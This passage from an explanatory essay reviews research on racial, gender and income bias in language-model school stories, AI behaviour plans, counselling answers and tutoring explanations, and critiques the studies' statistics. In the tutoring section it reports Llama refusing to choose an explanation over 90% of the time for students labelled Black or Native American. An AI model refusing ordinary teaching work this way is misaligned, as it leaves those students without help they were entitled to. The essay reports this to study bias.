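The gender pattern differed from the racial one. White girls had a ratio of 0.25 in the school stories, so the models made them stars four times as often as strugglers. Asian girls had a ratio of 0.45 and Asian boys 7.70. Shieh, Vassel and colleagues add in a later version of the paper, *Language Models Generate Widespread Intersectional Biases*, that girls were usually the stars in every subject, including mathematics. In the stories about work, women mostly had the junior role.

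Shieh and colleagues' best-known figures are far larger than these. They recalculated the ratio using only names strongly linked to one race, moved the cut-off for that link in steps from 1% to 100%, and took the median. For Latino boys in Claude 2.0's school stories, the median is 1,308.6. Such large ratios depend on a handful of stories. In a later abstract, Shieh and colleagues report that Claude made Juan the struggling student 1,380 times and the star once, so a second story with him as the star would have halved his ratio to 690. The direction of the bias is clear, but the plain counts are a better guide to its size than "thousands of times".

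### Maria, and the missing Native American students

Ratios do not fully measure stereotyping, so two of the researchers read samples of the stories, agreed on a list of recurring stereotypes and checked that they applied it consistently. The most frequent stereotype was the "perpetual foreigner", whom others treat as an outsider. In one Claude story, Maria has recently moved from Mexico, and John tutors her in Spanish, her native language. In a ChatGPT 4 story, a "cantankerous" Ahmed from Cairo needs help with both engineering and English.

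Vassel, Shieh and colleagues (2024) examined the school stories more closely in *The Psychosocial Impacts of Generative AI Harms*. Maria was the struggling student in about 93% of her appearances. Of her roles as a learner, 70% were in the humanities and social sciences and 30% in STEM (science, technology, engineering and mathematics), while Sarah's were split almost evenly. Vassel and colleagues conclude that Latina students are underrepresented in STEM stories and that gender alone cannot explain this.

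The 70/30 split is weaker evidence than it looks. Since Maria nearly always needs help, the split mostly shows which subjects she struggles in, and she struggles less often in science than in the humanities. Language lessons probably explain part of this, because a model that connects Maria with Mexico can easily set a story about her in a Spanish or English class. Vassel's remark in Stanford HAI's *How Harmful Are AI’s Biases on Diverse Student Populations?* (2024) that Maria does not appear in STEM in the rare stories where she is the star is more direct evidence of the stereotype.

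Native American students rarely appear in these stories. Vassel and colleagues found 47 school stories that mentioned Native Americans, and in more than three quarters of them, Native Americans were a historical topic that other people studied. In one, a student named Amy writes essays full of sympathy for "displaced Native Americans". One of the few Native American students, Ben, wins a national economics olympiad and "defied stereotypes", which presents his success as an exception. Shieh and colleagues counted 68 classroom stories with Native Americans only as a topic, which is inconsistent with Vassel and colleagues' count of 47. Both counts are tiny compared with the total of 150,000 school stories.

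### The census, the pair and the names

Stories do not have to match census demographics. A 100-word story has room for one or two people, and a teacher in New Mexico may reasonably want different characters from a teacher in Maine. The census is also an odd benchmark for classrooms, since American schoolchildren are less likely to be White than the overall population. Measured against schoolchildren, the surplus of White characters would be larger.

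The subordination ratio avoids this problem because it compares two roles within the same stories. If the models rarely used the name Maria for either role, its ratio could still be 1. A model that faithfully reproduced achievement gaps in real schools could have a ratio above 1. But if Latino students were three times as common among struggling students as among top ones, the ratio would be 3, far below those of Maria and Juan. Achievement gaps also don't explain why the models so seldom chose Maria when the prompt asked for one successful student.

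Asking for two students in a 100-word story distorts the results, because the writer has to make them easy to tell apart, and names from different ethnic groups are a simple way to do that. This would explain why Sarah and Maria appear together, but not why Maria almost always gets the lower grades. A prompt about two students who help each other, one good at algebra and the other at essays, would test whether the models still assign strengths based on names.

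Names are a rough sign of race. Italian, Portuguese and Filipino families also use Maria, and Florida's Latino population differs from that of Texas or California. The method counts a Black student called Sarah mostly as White. It barely works for Native Americans, because no name in the stories had much more than a 10% likelihood of belonging to one. A character called James could be Native American, and the method could not detect it. The omission figures therefore depend heavily on the name data, but a reader can count Maria's roles without assigning her a race.

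Shieh and colleagues are less careful with names when they interpret individual stories. They call Ahmed's mentor, Charlie, a "white savior", meaning a White character whose kindness rescues a helpless minority character, even though they calculate that someone named Charlie is only 31% likely to be White.

### Associations that nobody asked for

When a prompt states a student's race, as Tan and colleagues' prompts did, it may cue the model to treat race as relevant. A name such as Jamal is a weaker cue. Shieh and colleagues' prompts included neither race nor names, so the models must have learned to link "Maria" with "struggling" in training.

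It is still unclear which part of the training produced this pattern. Shieh and colleagues call the models "base models", but they tested the versions that the companies offered to the public, which had been through post-training. A ratio of 37 also doesn't mean that the corpus links Maria to failure 37 times as often as to success, because chatbots tend to reuse a few names and sampling settings can amplify a small bias, as in the earlier example of the engineer's pronoun. Thaler and colleagues' method of counting words in OLMo's published corpus would suit this question well, because a researcher could count the names that appear near "struggling student" and compare them with the names in stories OLMo writes.

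One cue remained in the prompts, which described the star student, but not the struggling student, as "American." This may have suggested that the struggling student came from somewhere else. Nguyen, Suresh and colleagues (2026) examined this in *Representational Harms in LLM-Generated Narratives Against Global Majority Nationalities* by searching the same 500,000 stories for nationalities other than American. They found 8,919 for the junior character and 145 for the senior one, a ratio of 61.5.

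Nguyen and colleagues then had a newer model, GPT-4.1 Nano, write 292,500 stories in which the senior character came from each of 195 countries in turn. If the models favoured whichever country the prompt mentioned, a star from Iran or Canada should also have helped foreigners. Only 172 stories gave a character another nationality, always the junior character, and 21 of those came from prompts about the United States, more than from prompts about any other country. They conclude that the bias centres on the United States. However, every prompt named a country, so the study cannot show what a model does when the prompt names none.

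### Newer models

GPT-4.1 Nano included a foreign junior character in its stories about Americans less than half as often as the models of 2023 did, although Nguyen and colleagues argue that it behaves much like them. They compared its rate of 1.4% with a rate of 1.8% in the old collection. But they calculated the 1.8% from all 500,000 stories, and half of those had no junior character. Among the other 250,000, the rate is 3.6%. Because they counted nationalities and not names, their result does not show whether the newer model still writes Maria as a struggling student.

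Nobody seems to have run the original mentoring prompts on a 2026 model and counted the names. The largest related test, *StereoTales* (Le Jeune, Duchesne and colleagues, 2026), collected more than 650,000 stories from 23 recent models in ten languages. Each prompt fixed one fact about the main character, such as a low income, and the researchers recorded what else the model added. They kept only pairings that occurred at least twice as often as they would if the two facts were unrelated, and 247 people in Britain judged which of these reinforced a harmful stereotype.

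All 23 models produced harmful pairings, and even the least biased had 20 to 30. In 14 models, characters from South or Central America had only a basic education 2.4 times as often as chance would predict. This resembles Maria's case, but the two numbers are not comparable, because here the prompt could state the character's origin and there was no star student for comparison. Le Jeune and colleagues also asked their raters whether each pattern was common in real life, which they treat as separate from harm. Low income and little schooling do go together, but a model that gives nearly every poor character little schooling can still encourage contempt for poor people.

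When a prompt doesn't indicate a character's gender, models differ widely in the gender they choose. Le Jeune and colleagues found that GPT-5.4 made 60% of its main characters women, while GPT-5 Mini made 60% men. The type of story may matter too. Girls were usually the stars in the classroom stories of 2023, but a 2026 study of stories about talking animals found that models used gender-neutral terms 57% of the time and made only 2% of the characters female, according to Tech Times UK's *AI Children's Stories Have a 'Neutrality' Problem* (2026). The study's lead author, Imani Finkley, told the University of Washington (2026) that models used "they/them" for a single animal only twice, compared with about 3% of responses from people.

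Gender can also shape the plot. For *He's tinkering in his shed while she cries in the kitchen*, McKenna and Tshuma (2026) gave 112 story prompts to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Copilot. In the stories, men had plans and ambitions, while women had emotions and caregiving roles. The sample is small and the source is a newspaper article, but the results suggest a difference that counting characters would miss.

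### What the stories might do to students

Vassel and colleagues argue that such stories could harm students through stereotype threat, in which worry about confirming a bad stereotype of one's own group can lower performance. They cite an experiment in which Asian American women did better on a mathematics test after a reminder of their ethnicity and worse after a reminder of their gender. A worksheet that again shows Maria as the failing student might act as a similar reminder.

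The argument is plausible but indirect. No students read the stories, and Vassel and colleagues chose the most egregious ones to illustrate the possible harms. Psychologists also disagree about how large and how reliable stereotype threat is. A student would read only a few of these stories, not all 13,580, although a teacher who generates worksheets every week could hand out many in a year. An experiment could give some classes texts with the names a model picks and other classes the same texts with the names shuffled, then compare the students' marks and sense of belonging in the subject.

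## Behaviour plans and counselling for students of different backgrounds

A behaviour plan tells school staff how to treat a real student, not an invented one like Maria in the generated stories. It covers how to respond when the student disrupts a lesson or hits someone, including how to calm the situation, what to reward and what consequence should follow. AI teacher's assistants now draft these plans in seconds. They also draft Individualized Education Programs, which are legally binding in the United States.

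In August 2025, Common Sense Media (2025), a nonprofit that assesses technology for families and schools, published a risk assessment of four such assistants: Gemini in Google Classroom, Khanmigo, Curipod and MagicSchool. It rated them a "moderate risk" overall and advised schools not to use them for behaviour plans or education programs, because the tools lack comprehensive data about the student and can show bias based on the student's perceived background.

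### Annie, Lakeesha and Kareem

The evidence of bias came from a name test on two of the four products, Gemini and MagicSchool. According to Chalkbeat's *AI teacher tools display racial bias when generating student behavior plans*, the testers wrote one prompt about a student who struggled with reading and behaved aggressively. They ran it 50 times with white-coded names and 50 times with Black-coded names, half of them male and half female. It is unclear from the published accounts whether the testers generated 100 plans with each tool or 100 in total.

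Gemini's plan for Annie recommended "consistent non-escalating responses" to aggression and consistent positive reinforcement. Lakeesha's plan recommended "immediate" responses to aggression and positive reinforcement for "desired behaviors". Kareem's plan advised the teacher to define expectations clearly and teach replacement behaviours, but did not mention reinforcement or how to respond to aggression.

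Accounts of the overall pattern report different findings. Chalkbeat reported more punitive measures for Black-coded names. In *More Schools Are Considering Education-Focused AI Tools* (Coffey, 2025), Robbie Torney, who directs AI programs at Common Sense Media, said that white-coded female names drew more supportive answers and Black-coded names drew shorter, less helpful ones. A computer can count the words in a plan, but someone has to decide what makes a plan punitive, and the examples show how hard that is. Teachers are ordinarily advised to respond promptly to aggression, Lakeesha's plan included positive reinforcement, as Annie's did, and Kareem's plan seems lacking in detail more than harsh.

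Neither Common Sense Media's *AI Teacher Assistants*, its public summary of the assessment, nor the press coverage reports how many plans contained each kind of advice, how the testers defined "supportive", or whether the people who compared the plans knew which name had produced each one. A reader who expects harsher plans for Black students may read neutral wording as harsh. The current version of Common Sense Media's *How we conduct AI risk assessments* states that the ratings reflect the judgement of its researchers and advisers and do not come from a formula. It also discloses that makers of some of the products assessed help to fund the work, but that Common Sense Media keeps editorial control. An earlier version of the page called the organization's results as an outside tester "imperfect and directional", which is a fair description of the name test.

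### Google's and MagicSchool's replies

Google and MagicSchool both told Chalkbeat that they could not replicate the finding, but Google switched off the Classroom shortcut that prompted teachers to "Generate behavior intervention strategies" while it did more testing. *Are AI Teacher Assistants Reliable?* (Prothero, 2025) reports that Google did this as a precaution. A Google spokesperson also pointed to the company's investment in diverse and representative training data. MagicSchool said it was working with Common Sense Media to improve its bias detection. Torney thought companies should consider withdrawing behaviour-plan tools until they had improved them.

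MagicSchool also told Chalkbeat that it instructs users not to enter students' names. According to its public statement on responsible AI, every teacher agrees to this rule when joining. A teacher who follows it could not produce the contrast between Annie and Lakeesha. The rule is sensible, since a name doesn't help explain why a child hits classmates. But a teacher in a hurry may paste in notes that contain the name.

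The companies' failure to replicate is hard to assess because the coverage leaves out how many plans they generated and how they compared them. MagicSchool also sends prompts to models from several suppliers and can switch when one shows "undesirable patterns", so a test in July and a check in August could involve different models.

### One plan at a time

Torney told Prothero that when he read individual plans for Black-coded names, he thought they were "pretty good". He saw the difference only when he compared the two full sets.

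Suppose, for example, that 15 of 50 plans (30%) for white-coded names recommend immediate consequences, compared with 25 of 50 (50%) for Black-coded names, a large gap. Now suppose a teacher happens to compare one plan from each set.

| Which plan recommends immediate consequences | Chance |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0.70 × 0.50 = 35% |
| Both | 0.30 × 0.50 = 15% |
| Only the one for the Black-coded name | 0.70 × 0.50 = 35% |
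| Only the one for the white-coded name | 0.30 × 0.50 = 15% |

The two plans agree half the time, and in another 15% of cases they differ in the opposite direction. A real teacher has even less evidence to judge by, because the two students have different histories, so the teacher would expect their plans to differ.

Common Sense Media worries most about novice teachers and argues that experienced ones can typically spot subtle bias, as quoted in Government Technology's *What Are the Risks of AI Assistants for Teachers?* That seems too optimistic for behaviour plans. Experience helps a teacher judge whether a plan suits a student, but the bias is a pattern that appears only across many plans. A school district could look for it by pooling hundreds of plans, but it would have to do so without federal guidance on AI bias in schools. Klein (2026) reported in December that the Trump administration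 had withdrawn that guidance, in *Trump Administration Scraps Biden-Era Guidance on AI Bias in Schools*.

Even 50 plans per group leave a wide margin of error. The standard error of the 20-point gap is the square root of (0.30 × 0.70)/50 + (0.50 × 0.50)/50, or about 9.6 percentage points, which gives a 95% interval of roughly 1 to 39 points. Comparing only the girls' names, with 25 plans in each group, would widen the interval to about −7 to 47 points, which includes zero.

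The same arithmetic applies to the companies' replies. If the true gap were 20 points, a new test with 50 plans per group would find a statistically significant gap only a little more than half the time. A company could run an honest check of that size, find no significant gap and still have a biased tool. Narrowing the confidence interval to plus or minus 5 points would take about 700 plans per group, which would be easy to generate but slow to read.

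### What a convincing repetition would need

Before anyone generates a plan, testers should write a definition of each outcome, such as "the plan removes the student from the room", so that they cannot later pick out features that happen to differ. At least two people should then score the plans with names and pronouns deleted, and report how often they agreed.

If a tester uses Annie 25 times and Lakeesha 25 times, any difference in the results may come from something peculiar to those two names. Using dozens of names per group, matched as closely as possible for the age and social class they suggest, would make race a more plausible explanation. Running the same test without a name would show whether the tool treats one group worse than an unnamed student or the other group better. The direction of a bias can change between versions of a model, so testers also need to record the version,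 which for MagicSchool would require the company's help.

*Autoscoring Anticlimax* (Hardy, 2026) reports a test of Khanmigo's assistant for education programs. In July 2024, Hardy asked it to write plans for a third-grade mathematics student who was "struggling in class" and "good at sports", changing only the student's race. The tool returned the same plan whenever it received the same prompt, so Hardy added spaces to the prompt to get different ones. After discarding duplicates and six plans for the wrong grade and subject, Hardy coded 69 plans by hand and published them with the counts.

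| Advice in the plan | Black (25 plans) | Hispanic (23) | White (21) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small-group or one-to-one teaching by the teacher | 28% | 43% | 81% |
| Tutoring by someone else | 4% | 0% | 29% |
| Timers to keep the student on task | 48% | 4% | 10% |
| Short-term behaviour goals | 68% | 61% | 24% |
| Consistent routines | 60% | 30% | 5% |
| Regular behaviour check-ins | 40% | 39% | 29% |

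The advice included more teaching for White students and more behaviour management for Black students, although the prompt mentioned no misbehaviour. Hardy tested 16 kinds of advice for differences, and 11 differed significantly at the usual 5% level, where chance alone would produce about one.

However, the prompts were deliberately poor. Hardy typed the student's race into the box meant for a disability, which encourages the tool to treat race as the problem to solve, and "good at sports" may itself evoke stereotypes. Plans that differ only because of extra spaces may also be too similar to count as 69 independent results, in which case the significance tests overstate the certainty. Still, the gaps are large, and readers can check the coding.

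### Six models as school counsellors

In *Sociodemographic Biases in Educational Counselling by Large Language Models* (2026), Adamczyk, Mieleszczenko-Kowszewicz and colleagues wrote 900 short case descriptions and had six models answer questions about them in the role of an experienced school counsellor. The questions were multiple-choice, so the test did not require judging the wording of the answers. The models were GPT-5.2, GPT-5-nano, two versions of DeepSeek v3.2, Grok 4.1 Fast and Gemini Flash 3.5.

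The vignettes covered ten situations, such as choosing a college, identifying gifted students and handling a discipline referral. Each situation had nine levels of detail, from "A student is being evaluated for college recommendations" to a record with a grade average, an attendance rate and disciplinary incidents, and each level had ten variants. In every vignette, Adamczyk and colleagues replaced "a student" with each of 14 labels. Eight combined race and gender, four gave a level of family income or class, and two described first-generation students and students from immigrant families. With three questions per vignette, the study collected 243,000 answers.

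Each answer received a score from 1 to 4, so on the college question 1 meant going straight to work and 4 meant a good university. The measure of bias is the average score with a label minus the average score for the control, "a student". Adamczyk and colleagues combined the three questions for a situation only when the answers tended to correlate, which they did in six of the ten situations. In those six, 111 of 756 combinations of situation, detail and label (14.7%) differed significantly from the control after a correction for the number of tests.

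Family income had the most consistent effect. In graduation planning, when the vignette gave only the income label, low-income students scored 0.59 below the control and affluent students 0.39 above it, a gap of almost a full step on a four-step scale. In college counselling, the figures were −0.42 and +0.47.

Scores for race varied by situation. With only the label provided, Asian girls scored 0.36 and Black girls 0.37 above the control in college counselling. Hispanic boys scored 0.28 below the control for gifted programmes and 0.36 below it for extracurricular activities.

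Students from poor families are less likely to finish college, and the graduation questions asked how likely the student was to succeed. Some of the income effect could therefore be a prediction from such statistics by a model that knows only that a student is poor. But a counsellor's prediction can help cause the outcome it predicts. The college question asked for a recommendation, and a lower answer steers the student away from university whatever the reason for it.

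### How the models compare with teachers

Adamczyk and colleagues compared these patterns with earlier research on teachers. No human counsellors answered the vignettes, so the comparison covers only the direction of the biases, not their size. Teachers tend to expect less of students from poorer families than of other students with the same results, and the models did too. Teachers also tend to expect more of Asian students, especially in mathematics, and the models favoured Asian students.

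Earlier studies found that teachers underestimate Black students' potential, but the models rated Black girls above an unlabelled student for college. Adamczyk and colleagues think overcorrection during training is a likely reason, and it might also explain the praise in essay feedback.

Oddly, when a vignette called the student "inconsistent and sometimes disengaged" and gave no figures, almost every label raised the score. Black boys, for example, scored 0.56 above the control for gifted programmes. Adamczyk and colleagues describe this as compensation, as if the models were offsetting the criticism. But they report the rise for all racial groups, including White students. An overcorrection in favour of disadvantaged students should not raise White students' scores, so part of the effect may come from adding any description to "a student".

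GPT-5.2 had the smallest biases, with only one of the 14 labels, working-class, making a significant difference. Grok ranked students by class more strongly than the other models did. The two DeepSeek systems are modes of one model. The mode that answers immediately was close to average. DeepSeek Reasoner, which works through the question before answering, favoured every racial group, and Hispanic boys most strongly compared with the other models. Both modes share the same training text, so the text alone cannot explain the gap between them.

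### Why vague descriptions enlarge the gaps

Across all labels, the average size of the bias, ignoring its direction, was 0.19 for vague descriptions and 0.07 for vignettes with concrete figures. For the income and class labels, it fell from 0.31 when the model had only the label to 0.08 when it also had average grades and attendance. For race, it fell from 0.15 to 0.06.

Anyone who predicts from incomplete information faces the same problem. A sensible estimate for a student mixes the student's own record with the average for the group, and the record's weight, w, grows as the record becomes more informative:

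estimate = w × record + (1 − w) × group average

If two groups' averages differ by 0.6 points (an invented figure), the estimates for two students with identical records, one from each group, differ by (1 − w) × 0.6, where w is the weight given to a student's own record. With no record, w is 0 and the gap is the full 0.6 points. With a detailed record and a w of 0.75, the gap is 0.15 points. A model that had learned group averages from its training text would behave much like this.

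The formula cannot explain why vague criticism raised nearly every group's score in the study by Adamczyk and colleagues. It also predicts that detail shrinks a bias, but in one case detail reversed it. The models attributed immigrant students' difficulties to lack of effort, rather than outside circumstances, more than the control's when the description was vaguely positive (−0.25), and less when it gave average figures (+0.30). DeepSeek Reasoner kept a bias of +0.29 even with average figures.

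The questions may also explain part of the threefold drop. A grade average of 3.8 and 96% attendance leave little reason to choose any answer but the highest, whatever the label, and the score cannot go above 4.

### Whether vagueness explains the behaviour plans

The prompt in the name test resembled the vaguest vignettes. It described a student who read poorly and behaved aggressively, and the published accounts mention no record of particular incidents. Hardy's prompts gave even less detail. In both tests the tool had to base most of the plan on general associations, so a weak cue like a name could have had more influence than it would beside a full record. When Tan and colleagues gave models a whole essay to comment on, names had small and noisy effects on the feedback.

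The direction of the effect doesn't fit, though, because in the counselling vignettes closest to the name test, those with vague criticism, labelling students as Black raised their scores. Gemini Flash, a newer relative of the model behind Google's tool, was the most favourable to Black students of the six models and raised scores most for students whom the vignette vaguely criticised.

The difference in tasks is a more likely explanation than explicit labels triggering such compensation where names do not. Hardy also used explicit labels, and Black students still received more behaviour management. A model may be generous when rating a student's potential but focus on problems and measures when writing a plan. It could therefore rate a Black student highly and still choose timers over tutoring. Adamczyk and colleagues also asked how severe a disciplinary response should be, which would have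 tested this directly, but they do not report the results by group.

A vague prompt can therefore explain how a student's name could affect the plan, but not why students with Black-coded names got worse plans. An experiment could separate these two questions by running the same behaviour prompt with and without a concrete account of the incidents, and with a name, a label or neither.

### Richer records

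Adamczyk and colleagues recommend that schools' AI systems ask for detailed, objective information about the student, and Common Sense Media likewise tells teachers to describe a student's learning needs and challenges. One teacher interviewed by Edutopia, an education magazine, already gives ChatGPT a student's reading level, recent test results, interests and frustrations, but no name. She says this has more than halved the four to six hours that a solid education program can take.

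A detailed record can still identify a student after the name is removed. In a small school, a reading level, a recent test and a hobby may be enough. The record may also contain implicit cues to the student's background, such as a note that he translates for his grandmother.

A more serious problem is that schools' records contain schools' own biases. Black students in the United States face higher suspension rates than white students and, as Chalkbeat notes, are more likely to receive harsh discipline for subjective offences such as "disruptive behavior". The review *Artificial intelligence in gifted and talented education* raises the same concern about models trained on existing records and teachers' ratings, which can contain income and ethnic bias.

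Suppose two boys each disrupt ten lessons in a term, and their teachers write up two incidents for one and four for the other. A tool that ignored race would still give the second boy the stricter plan. A paired-prompt test would miss the difference in reporting, because both prompts contain the same record. Adamczyk and colleagues' vignettes used this design, so their finding that figures reduce bias assumes that the figures are fair.

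The kind of detail therefore matters as well as the amount. "Pushed a classmate who had taken his book, and calmed down after five minutes outside" is more useful than a judgement like "aggressive", because another adult could have checked it and it gives the tool a trigger and a response that worked. A teacher who has written several such notes has already done much of the planning. This fits Common Sense Media's advice not to use these tools for behaviour plans, since a sound plan takes information from several sources over a long period.

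## Tutors that teach the same question differently

A teacher can correct a behaviour plan before using it, but an AI tutor talks directly to the student, who can't tell that a classmate would have been given a harder explanation. Weissburg and colleagues tested whether nine models change how they teach depending on a student's group, using more than 17,000 explanations of over 4,000 subjects.

### Picking and writing explanations for a labelled student

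In the ranking task, the model was given several explanations of one subject at different levels and picked the best one for a student described in terms such as "a low-income student". The explanations came from sources such as a WIRED video series in which experts explain a subject at five levels, a news site for English learners with three versions of each story, and competition mathematics problems. In the generation task, the model wrote its own explanation of one of 207 subjects. Weissburg and colleagues estimated each explanation's difficulty by averaging the scores from three readability formulas, which convert features such as sentence length into a US school grade.

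The researchers tested 27 labels in six categories: race and ethnicity, sex and gender, disability, religion, national origin and income. They used three reference labels that describe knowledge (beginner, average and expert) to check whether the models adjusted difficulty sensibly.

To compare categories, Weissburg and colleagues normalized the results. They took a label's average difficulty, subtracted the average for its category and divided by a standard deviation, so that 0 means the label made no difference. Mean Absolute Bias (MAB) is the average distance of a category's labels from 0. Maximum Difference Bias (MDB) is the distance between the highest label and the lowest. Two invented categories show how the scores differ:

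| Category | Normalized scores | MAB | MDB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three income levels | −0.3, 0, +0.3 | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| Six other labels | five at +0.1, one at −0.5 | 0.17 | 0.60 |

MDB is the same in both rows, although in the second row only one group differs from the others. Neither score shows which group received the harder material.

The published formula has a flaw that affects comparisons between categories. It divides by the standard deviation of the label averages within a category, so both scores would stay the same if every gap in that category were ten times as large. Weissburg and colleagues may have avoided this by using the spread of individual answers instead, but the formula does not show that.

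### Income, disability and the discarded refusals

For the three models that completed every test (GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 405B), income had the highest MAB, and income and disability had the highest MDB. Race and gender had the lowest scores on both measures. In nearly all experiments, the income labels followed the same pattern as the reference labels, so the models seem to have treated being rich or poor much like being an expert or a beginner.

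The low score for race excludes Llama's refusals to choose an explanation, which Weissburg and colleagues removed before calculating the scores. Llama refused more than 90% of the time when the student was "black" or "native american", and less than 20% of the time for every other label. A student whose tutor refuses to teach is worse off than one who gets a slightly easier text, so Llama's race score leaves out the largest difference.

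The direction of a bias could also depend on the task. When GPT-4o chose among news articles, it gave disabled students harder versions than it gave non-disabled students. When it wrote explanations, it gave disabled students simpler ones. A tutor that retrieves lessons from a library and a tutor that writes its own could misjudge the same student in opposite ways, even if both use the same model.

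The explanations differed in content as well as difficulty. When asked to explain exchange rates, GPT-4o told a low-income student about trading apples with a friend and a high-income student about international business. It presented plumbing to a Christian student as stewardship of God's gifts. All the models often answered the Hispanic student in Spanish, although the prompt was in English and they answered every other student in English.

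Every prompt asked the model to suit the student's "experience and prior knowledge" but gave only a group label. As with the vaguest counselling vignettes, the model could rely only on what it associated with the group. Weissburg and colleagues compare this to a tutor's first meeting with a student, and expect that an AI tutor might correct itself as it learns more. That correction might be slow, because a student who gets easy questions has few chances to show that they are too easy.

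### Students with several disadvantages

Students belong to several groups at once. In *Compounding Disadvantage*, Gupta, Patil and colleagues (2026) gave four models profiles of engineering students in India and the United States. An Indian profile combined caste, income, gender, disability, location, type of college, school board and the language of the student's schooling. They sampled 100 profiles for each country, from 5,184 possible Indian profiles and 4,860 American ones. The models explained mathematics problems and questions from India's national engineering entrance examination, and the researchers measured the grade level of the explanations with the same readability formulas.

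In both countries, every model gave high-income students more complex explanations than low-income students, though the typical gap was modest. On the entrance-exam questions, GPT-4o-mini wrote at grade 11.11 for high-income Indian students and 10.68 for low-income ones. It wrote at grade 10.57 for disabled American students and 11.33 for others. After a correction for the number of tests, most comparisons by race and caste showed no significant difference, consistent with Weissburg and colleagues' findings.

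The gap between the most and least privileged profiles reached 2.55 grade levels. Gupta and colleagues conclude that disadvantages compound, meaning that their combined effect exceeds the sum of their separate effects. Part of their evidence does not support this. The variation in grade level grew from 3.77 to 5.31 as they added attributes to the profiles one at a time, but it would also grow if each attribute only added its own effect.

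The comparison of pairs is better evidence. High-income students at an Indian Institute of Technology (IIT), the top tier of colleges, received explanations 1.15 grade levels above those for low-income students at state colleges. In GPT-4o-mini's answers, income alone accounted for 0.43 grade levels and college type for roughly 0.35, which add up to about 0.8, less than the observed gap. But with only 100 profiles, each combination of college and income rests on a few students who also differ in other ways. The disability penalty did not grow steadily with disadvantage. It was largest for students from Scheduled Tribes (1.06 grade levels), but smaller for students from Scheduled Castes (0.54) than for those from the General category (0.74), which has no such disadvantage.

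Gupta and colleagues' claims about medium of instruction are hard to reconcile. They call it the largest single effect in India, but its standardized effect sizes (0.14 to 0.26) are well below the largest for income (0.81). They also report that IIT students schooled in Hindi or a regional language received explanations about 2.6 grade levels simpler than their English-schooled peers did, which would exceed the 2.55 they give for all the disadvantages combined.

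Some attributes in the profiles could justify a different explanation. Admission to an IIT requires passing a very hard exam, so a harder explanation for an IIT student could be reasonable. A student schooled in Hindi may prefer plainer English. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that simpler English can help, but object that the model inferred the need from a label. Income is a weaker guide to what a student needs, particularly among IIT students, who all passed the same exam. Yet low-income IIT students from disadvantaged castes received explanations about 0.9 grade levels simpler than those given to their privileged peers.

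Their most striking example also shows that a readability score doesn't measure whether an explanation is correct. Two students asked for the phase angle in a circuit with a lamp and a capacitor. Qwen 2.5-32B answered the privileged IIT student at a grade level of 18.66 and a disabled, low-income rural student at 8.42. The simpler answer used so much of its length limit on definitions that it was cut off. Both answers make the same mistake of subtracting 100 volts from 200 to find the voltage across the capacitor. With alternating current, the correct figure is about 173 volts.

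### Scoring how a tutor teaches

Grade level measures how a tutor words an explanation, but much of tutoring is deciding when to hint, correct or keep quiet. *EduFair-Bench* (Zhao, Radmehr and colleagues, 2026) scored these decisions. Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B, TutorRL-7B and DeepSeek-R1-70B each tutored a simulated student through 907 mathematics problems, 500 physics questions and 500 chemistry questions. GPT-5-mini worked through a 30% sample to limit costs.

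Llama-3.1-8B always played the student, using the same prompt, which told it to be "struggling and unmotivated", make mistakes and often ask for the answer. The tutor's prompt told it to guide the student without giving the answer away, and included one of nine facts about the student: female or male; native-born or immigrant; first language English or another language; and from a low-income, middle-class or high-income family. The tutor and student exchanged messages until the tutor revealed or confirmed the answer, for at most ten turns.

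Another model, gpt-oss-120b, judged every tutor turn on five behaviours.

| Behaviour | What earns the mark |
|---|---|
| Recognizing mistakes | The tutor responds to the student's particular error |
| Withholding the answer | The tutor does not reveal the answer or a key step |
| Scaffolding | The tutor asks for one concrete step and leaves the student to do it |
| Actionability | The turn ends with a specific task that takes some thought |
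| Corrective tone | The tutor softens the correction with praise, a hedge or a guiding question |

Zhao and colleagues checked the judge against three human annotators on 180 turns and found agreement between 0.79 and 1.00 on a scale where 1 is perfect. The judge scored tutors too highly when they asked a question and then answered it themselves. Zhao and colleagues argue that this error affects all groups equally and so cannot create a gap. That is true only if tutors answer their own questions equally often for every group. If they do so more often for immigrant students, the inflated scores make the gap look smaller than it is.

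The mark for tone is also a weak measure of quality. The judge is instructed to reward any softened correction, so a tutor that heaped empty praise on one group would score well. The studies of written comments on essays showed that too much praise is one way models fail students.

### The paired test and r

Each question gives a pair of scores, such as the share of turns in which the tutor recognized the student's mistakes when told she was an immigrant, and the same share when told she was native-born. Zhao and colleagues subtract one from the other, which cancels out the difficulty of the question. They then rank the differences by size, ignoring the sign, and add up the ranks of the positive differences (W+) and of the negative ones (W−). The effect size is

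r = (W+ − W−) / (W+ + W−)

Suppose five questions give differences of +0.5, −0.4, +0.3, −0.2 and +0.1. Their ranks are 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1, so W+ is 5 + 3 + 1 = 9, W− is 4 + 2 = 6, and r is 3/15 = 0.2. If every difference had the same sign, r would be 1 or −1.

r is based on ranks, so it measures how consistently one group scores better, not by how much. A tutor that gave boys a slightly better score on every question would have an r of 1. The sums leave out questions on which both groups score the same, so when most questions are tied, r describes only the remaining few. Zhao and colleagues treat an r of at least 0.10 in either direction as meaningful in practice.

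### Which labels mattered most

Zhao and colleagues summarize their results by averaging the absolute value of r over the five behaviours. The largest value, 0.281, was for first language with DeepSeek in physics. DeepSeek's value for immigration in physics was 0.216, and GPT-5-mini's for first language was 0.206. They conclude that language and immigration cues cause larger gaps than gender and family income. The pattern is less clear when their figures are averaged over the three subjects.

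| Tutor | Gender | Family income | First language | Immigration | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| TutorRL-7B | 0.09 | 0.08 | 0.15 | 0.06 | 0.10 |
| DeepSeek-R1-70B | 0.03 | 0.09 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 0.12 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.12 | 0.13 | 0.12 | 0.09 | 0.11 |
| All five | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

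First language does have the highest value, but immigration ties with family income only because of DeepSeek. Without DeepSeek, first language and family income tie at 0.106, and immigration is the lowest of the four at 0.081. The finding holds for the most extreme values but not for tutors in general.

Zhao and colleagues also report that capability did not predict fairness. Llama-3.1-8B, which they treat as the weakest tutor, had the smallest gaps and exceeded the 0.10 threshold in only one of twelve combinations of subject and student attribute. The other four tutors (two 7B models, a 70B model and a commercial one) exceeded it in five to seven combinations, and their average gaps barely differ. They give no overall teaching score for each tutor, so "capability" here is judged by the models' size and reputation.

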